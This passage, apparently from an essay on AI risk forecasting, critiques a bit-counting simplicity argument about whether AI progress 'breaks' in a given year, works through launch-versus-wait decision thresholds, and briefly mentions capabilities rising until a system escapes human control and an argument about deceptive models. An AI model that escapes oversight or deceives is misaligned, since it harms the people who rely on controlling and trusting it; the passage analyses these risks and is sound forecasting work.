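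The gap is also tiny. Specifying one year out of the next 64 takes six bits, far fewer than it takes to explain a single unfamiliar concept. Those six bits count only against a break in a particular year. A break at some time in the period could come in any of the 64 years, each with 1/64 of the weight, and adding those weights together cancels the six bits. That leaves only the bits needed to say that a break occurs at all, and the argument doesn't include a measurement of those.

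"AI continues as before" might still end in catastrophe, because capabilities could keep improving along a smooth trend until a system was able to escape human control. To treat the two as rival hypotheses, a forecaster would have to say what each predicts about control as capabilities grow.

The argument could still change a decision if someone repaired these faults. A forecaster who is choosing between launching now and waiting ten years, and who gives equal odds to risks of 5 and 90 per cent, needs only about 1.3 bits in favour of the low-risk models to prefer launching. The forecaster who started at 13.5 per cent would launch either way. The argument about deceptive models is more likely to pass the tests than the other argument, because researchers can train a network many times and count the results, but they have only one history of AI to examine.
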